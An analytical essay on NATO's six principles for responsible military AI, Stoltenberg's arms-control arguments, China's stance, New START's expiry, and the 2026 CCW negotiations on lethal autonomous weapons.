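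In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argue that the same principle of responsible use requires different things in different operations. An underwater drone classifies noisy signals in seconds, so its operator needs to see the confidence level of each classification. A satellite operator often has hours or days to avoid a collision and can audit the calculation. Meerveld and Lindelauf combine five domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict into 75 contexts, and warn that armed forces apply the principles inconsistently because they lack clear guidance.

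Flexible norms can also weaken over time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians could gradually decline as armed forces accept less human judgement and rely on probabilities instead. The six principles offer little defence against this, because what counts as appropriate can change too.

AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports doubts about Maven among some allies, mostly over who supplies it. The Dutch parliament wants a European alternative to Palantir within two years, and France has tested its own command system.

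### The British work on space

Stoltenberg's other model was Britain's effort at the United Nations to agree on responsible behaviour in space. Space poses a problem similar to AI's. A satellite that can repair another satellite can also disable one, so counting satellites would not show which were weapons. Britain therefore proposed focusing on what states do. In December 2020 the General Assembly adopted a British-led resolution inviting governments to describe which actions in space they considered responsible or threatening. A UN working group took up the subject in 2022 and 2023 but could not agree on a final report.

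The most concrete result came from a related American initiative. In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the surface, and dozens of states have since made the same promise. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call for such commitments. Russia and China, which had both destroyed their own satellites in tests, voted against.

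In Washington, Stoltenberg described the purpose of the UN work as "preventing the use of anti-satellite missiles and directed energy weapons", according to NATO's transcript. The pledge is much narrower, since it covers only tests of one kind of missile and does not cover lasers or use in war.

The example of space partly supports Stoltenberg's argument, since governments did agree on a restraint there without setting numerical limits. But the act they agreed to restrain is very easy to detect. A missile that destroys a satellite scatters debris that other countries can track for years, while a change to a drone's targeting software leaves no such trace. The closest equivalent for AI would be a promise about something outsiders can see, but NATO's six principles mostly concern what happens inside armed forces and their computers.

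### The objection from the nuclear ban treaty

Stoltenberg rejected the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons partly because it lacked verification. In the 2023 speech he urged governments to push back against it, and a few sentences later offered the AI principles as the beginning of a universal standard. The principles have no verification either, since they don't provide for inspections among allies or by rivals. The third principle uses the word, but only in the engineering sense of NATO or an ally checking its own systems.

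He was also a little unfair to the ban treaty. It requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to cooperate with an international authority in verifying that the state has eliminated its weapons. Its weakness is that it left members to designate that authority later.

Stoltenberg could reasonably have replied that the AI principles require no ally to disarm. His main objection in Copenhagen, as NATO recorded it, was that the world would not be safer if the allies gave up nuclear weapons while Russia, China and North Korea kept theirs. If Russia ignores the AI principles, an ally that has tested its software properly and can switch it off is no worse defended and may be better defended.

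This reply works only while the principles require so little. If they became a rule that a person must approve every attack, and Russia secretly broke it, Russian drones could keep fighting under jamming while allied drones waited for a radio signal. Cheating would bring a military advantage, so NATO would have good reason to demand the verification it demands for nuclear weapons. Stoltenberg could consistently accept a code of good practice without verification, but not arms control that restrained anyone, which may be why he asked for "verification and compliance" in the same speech.

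### Writing the rules while staying ahead

Stoltenberg wanted NATO both to lead in military AI and to write the rules for it. He told GLOBSEC that "technological dominance" had always been key to the alliance's success. In Copenhagen, a questioner asked whether NATO needed something like COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc. Stoltenberg did not propose reviving it, but according to NATO's transcript he said that keeping the technological edge meant "not sharing everything with other countries".

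NATO's AI strategy has the same two aims, to "lead by example" in responsible use and to "accelerate and mainstream" the adoption of AI. The two are often compatible. Testing, for example, supports responsible use and also makes for better weapons, since a commander has little use for a targeting system that fails outside the laboratory. The review board's founding document makes this argument, stating that responsible practices will help give the allies an advantage over competitors.

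The two aims would conflict if a rule required NATO to give up something useful. The principles contain no such rule, so the allies have not had to choose. In the INF talks Washington had missiles to trade away, but Stoltenberg never said which AI capability the allies might give up in return for restraint by others.

### The case for a binding treaty

Others wanted states to go straight to binding rules. In December 2021, two months after NATO adopted its principles, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states meeting under the CCW to plan restrictions on "certain types of autonomous weapons", which he described as able to choose targets and kill people without human interference. Air & Space Forces Magazine covered his appeal alongside a debate held a week earlier by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Jonathan Kewley, a technology lawyer, argued there that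 AI could prove as toxic as nuclear weapons or worse, and that nobody would build in the necessary human control unless a treaty including the United States and China required it. Xiaolan Fu, an Oxford professor of technology and development, also supported a treaty and thought even starting a dialogue would be progress.

Hegseth's memo has since strengthened their case. He could change course on AI without notice, whereas the United States had to give six months' formal notice before leaving the INF Treaty, which gave allies and opponents time to respond. A treaty would not necessarily have stopped him, as the United States still left the INF Treaty when it wanted to.

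David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, disagreed with Kewley and Fu. He asked the audience to imagine an attack by a drone swarm. He said NATO could not defend itself without AI, because "you need AI in that case in order to be able to counter AI".

Van Weel was right that people may be too slow to stop a large swarm, and a ban on all military AI would leave a country that obeyed it exposed to one that did not. His example is a much weaker argument against Guterres's proposal, because a treaty could ban weapons that select and kill people while allowing systems that shoot down drones. But software for recognising drones is similar to software for recognising people, so a state with a legal defence would already have much of what it needed for an illegal weapon.

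A treaty also faced a practical obstacle, because the CCW works by consensus and Washington had already rejected one. In 2021 the alternative to principles was therefore probably no agreement at all. Five years later, states had still not agreed on what they wanted from any of the international processes on military AI, according to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026).

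Van Weel did not want to hand over lethal decisions to machines. He called the AI of 2021 "very rudimentary" and thought it was far from ready even to help people make such decisions. A little over three years later, NATO bought Maven, partly to speed up decisions. Restraint based on the technology's weaknesses ends when the technology improves, and the six principles provide no firmer restraint.

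## Whether rivals would accept the same rules

NATO can set a standard for its own members, but the standard becomes universal only if other military powers follow it. Stoltenberg concentrated on China, asking Beijing to limit its nuclear warheads and to discuss rules for military AI. China has consistently refused to negotiate limits on warheads. It has been more willing to talk about AI, and by 2026 the United States was at least as reluctant as China to sign anything new.

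### China and nuclear limits

After the Brussels speech in October 2019, the moderator asked Stoltenberg whether China would agree that transparency was in its interest. He admitted that China did not. According to NATO's transcript, which marks part of the question as inaudible, a Chinese foreign ministry official in the audience then confirmed that China had no interest in three-way talks with the United States and Russia. The official agreed that an arms race was in no one's interest and asked which countries besides China Stoltenberg wanted to include.

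The question was a good one because SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, estimated that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, roughly as many as France and less than a twentieth of the American or Russian total. Stoltenberg named no country besides China. He said China was different because it was becoming a major military power, with the world's second-largest defence budget, and he called Washington's idea of three-way talks "a good approach". He did not mention that Britain and France, both NATO allies, also have nuclear weapons, which Russia wants any wider agreement to cover.

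China's official reason for refusing to join the talks is that its arsenal is much smaller than the American one. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would happily join the next day if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level, which he knew would not happen. A Chinese government white paper of November 2025 likewise puts the main responsibility for disarmament on the states with the largest arsenals.

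Stoltenberg replied that China would benefit from predictability and avoid the cost of an arms race. In 2023 he told the Washington conference that "verifiable limits" on China's arsenal would be in its own interest. This argument was not very persuasive for a country with a few hundred warheads. Equal limits would have required nothing of China, but limits at existing levels would have made its inferiority permanent. A small force also depends partly on secrecy to survive a first strike, and inspections could show an enemy where the weapons are.

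The case for China to join arms control gets stronger as its arsenal grows. SIPRI estimated that China had 600 warheads by 2025, and Stoltenberg cited a forecast of 1,500 by 2035. With 1,500 warheads, China would have more to trade and less to fear from inspectors, though its government does not yet see it that way.

New START, which limited the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. Inspectors had made no visits under it since March 2020, at first because of the pandemic and later because Russia would not let them back. Washington and Moscow had used the treaty's only permitted extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same, and Trump said it sounded like a good idea. But when the treaty expired, Trump called for a new, modernised treaty instead. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had said the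 day before that real arms control was impossible without China.

China's foreign ministry regretted the treaty's end and repeated that it would not join nuclear disarmament talks at this stage. Stoltenberg had wanted to keep the American-Russian limits while bringing China in, but in 2026 China's absence became an argument for letting them expire.

### The offer to discuss AI

When a Danish diplomat asked in April 2023 how to engage China, Stoltenberg treated AI separately from warheads. According to NATO's transcript, he said NATO staff were already in regular contact with Beijing, including on the military use of new technologies. He had also met the Chinese foreign minister some months earlier. His "rules of the road" would follow a discussion of the principles NATO had already adopted.

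That sequence was a problem because China had no part in writing the principles. It also did not help that Wendy Sherman, then US deputy secretary of state, had just told the same audience that she believed Xi Jinping intended to change the international order and that the United States would "compete vigorously" with China.

In December 2021, two months after NATO adopted its AI strategy, China submitted its own position paper on military AI to the states meeting under the CCW. Like NATO, China wanted weapons to remain under human control and to comply with the laws of war. It also urged states, especially major powers, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage.

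The two sides differ mainly on the last demand. Stoltenberg wanted the allies to keep their technological edge, and the six principles let them do so. China was in effect asking the allies to give up that edge, and each side was offering rules that would require it to give up little.

China's proposal on autonomous weapons has the same feature. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, China suggested banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. A weapon would count as unacceptable only if it was lethal, operated without any human involvement, could not be stopped once started, killed indiscriminately, and taught itself to behave in ways its makers did not expect. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, and the ban would not cover a drone with an off switch.

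### What governments have signed

In February 2023, two months before Stoltenberg's Washington speech, the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These promises are very close to NATO's principles, so the list of endorsers is a fair measure of how widely such principles can win acceptance. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, including most of NATO, but not China, Russia or India.

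The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) were an attempt at wider agreement. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a short, general call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China declined to endorse it.

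At the third summit, in A Coruña in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles on 5 February 2026, the day New START expired. Britain, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China did not. The American refusal was not very surprising, since it came less than a month after Hegseth's memo on faster adoption of military AI. It meant that the ally with the most advanced military AI had stopped promoting the kind of standard that Stoltenberg wanted others to accept.

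The most important promise between Washington and Beijing concerns AI and nuclear weapons, though it does not limit warheads. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that states should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", wording China had used in its 2021 position paper. No public evidence links the statement to Stoltenberg's offer.

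The Lima statement shows that China will accept a rule on military AI from a rival when it helps to shape the wording and gives up little, since no leader is likely to want a machine to decide on nuclear war. But neither government can check from outside whether the other is complying. The statement also does not limit how much a leader may rely on AI for warnings or advice, so a president with six minutes to act on an AI system's alarm would still satisfy it by formally making the decision.

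### Rutte's message in Berlin

A month after New START expired and the United States declined to sign in A Coruña, Mark Rutte sent a message to NATO's annual arms control conference, which met in Berlin. NATO's text of the message does not name New START or mention NATO's AI principles or a universal standard. It refers to China only as a country expanding its nuclear arsenal "without transparency".

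Stoltenberg's 2023 speech had presented AI mainly as a risk. Rutte gave the risks only one short sentence. He recommended AI for verification and said that new technologies could "significantly enhance our ability to deter and defend".

The message was short, and the six principles remain NATO policy, so it would be wrong to infer that Rutte had abandoned them. He also said the stronger the allies are, the more successful their dialogue on arms control. The INF talks partly support this view, but it would apply to AI only if the allies were willing to trade away some of their strength, and Rutte did not suggest that they were.

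### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Rivals have come closest to a shared text on autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia and China, and any party can block a decision.

A group of government experts (GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, spent three years drafting "elements" of a possible agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese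 news site 日本時事新聞, reported that the final elements leave out systems where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

Under the elements, states should use these weapons within a responsible human chain of command, and responsibility cannot pass to the machine. States should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to deactivate a weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

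Much of this resembles NATO's six principles, especially those on responsibility, governability and bias. Russia and China therefore let through, in general terms, much of what NATO wanted. That does not mean they adopted NATO's text, since states had agreed under the CCW in 2019, two years before NATO had any AI principles, that accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

The experts reached consensus partly by leaving out the hardest questions. 日本時事新聞 reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) pointed out that the experts had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war and could not agree on what to ban. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or behave in ways users cannot predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but was left out of the final text.

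### What the November conference decided

The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what to do with the elements. The positions below come from 日本時事新聞's account of the conference papers.

| Proposal | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
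| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new, binding protocol to the CCW | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| A further proposal in the conference papers | A new, binding protocol to the CCW | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is still open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

In its working paper, the United States argued that states could apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The point about speed is fair, but Washington's own timetable would have postponed even a first non-binding version until 2029. The seven countries replied, in effect, that states had already discussed their remaining differences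 for years and should now settle them by negotiating.

The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has two years to write an instrument explaining how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should put those rules into practice. It must also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The previous mandate covered only the elements of such an instrument.

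The wording shows how narrow the agreement was. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and states had settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Russia's objection to the rules of procedure forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings, according to a Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The conference never adopted its agenda.

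### Where the allies and the campaigners stood

NATO members had no common position in Geneva. The United States opposed binding rules, as did Russia and Israel, while Belgium was one of the seven countries asking for a protocol within a year.

The split was already clear three weeks earlier, on 29 October 2026, when the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. In 2025 the Assembly had asked them only to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, 日本時事新聞 reported. The United States was the only NATO member to vote against. China abstained, which put it closer to most of NATO on this question than the United States was.

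Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters of binding rules halfway through the conference. The campaign called the conference's result "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported the complaint of Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year". The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity but thought the number of countries in favour of negotiations sent a strong signal.

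Officials were more positive. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry as welcoming "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, compared the outcome to a glass that was half full or half empty, ABC News reported. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters that the outcome "could have been much worse".

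The campaigners have the better case on legal force. The expert group must adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so the governments that refused to negotiate a binding protocol in 2026 can block a recommendation for one. A protocol would also bind only the states that joined it. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol against blinding lasers, but states agreed to that ban before any army had used the weapon, whereas several armies already want autonomous drones.

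Some observers and former officers therefore suggested a process outside the CCW, The News International reported. Governments banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could include the bans the ICRC wants, but the three powers would probably stay out again. The alternative is to keep negotiating with them and accept whatever they will agree to. The CCW's experts meet next on 1 March 2027.
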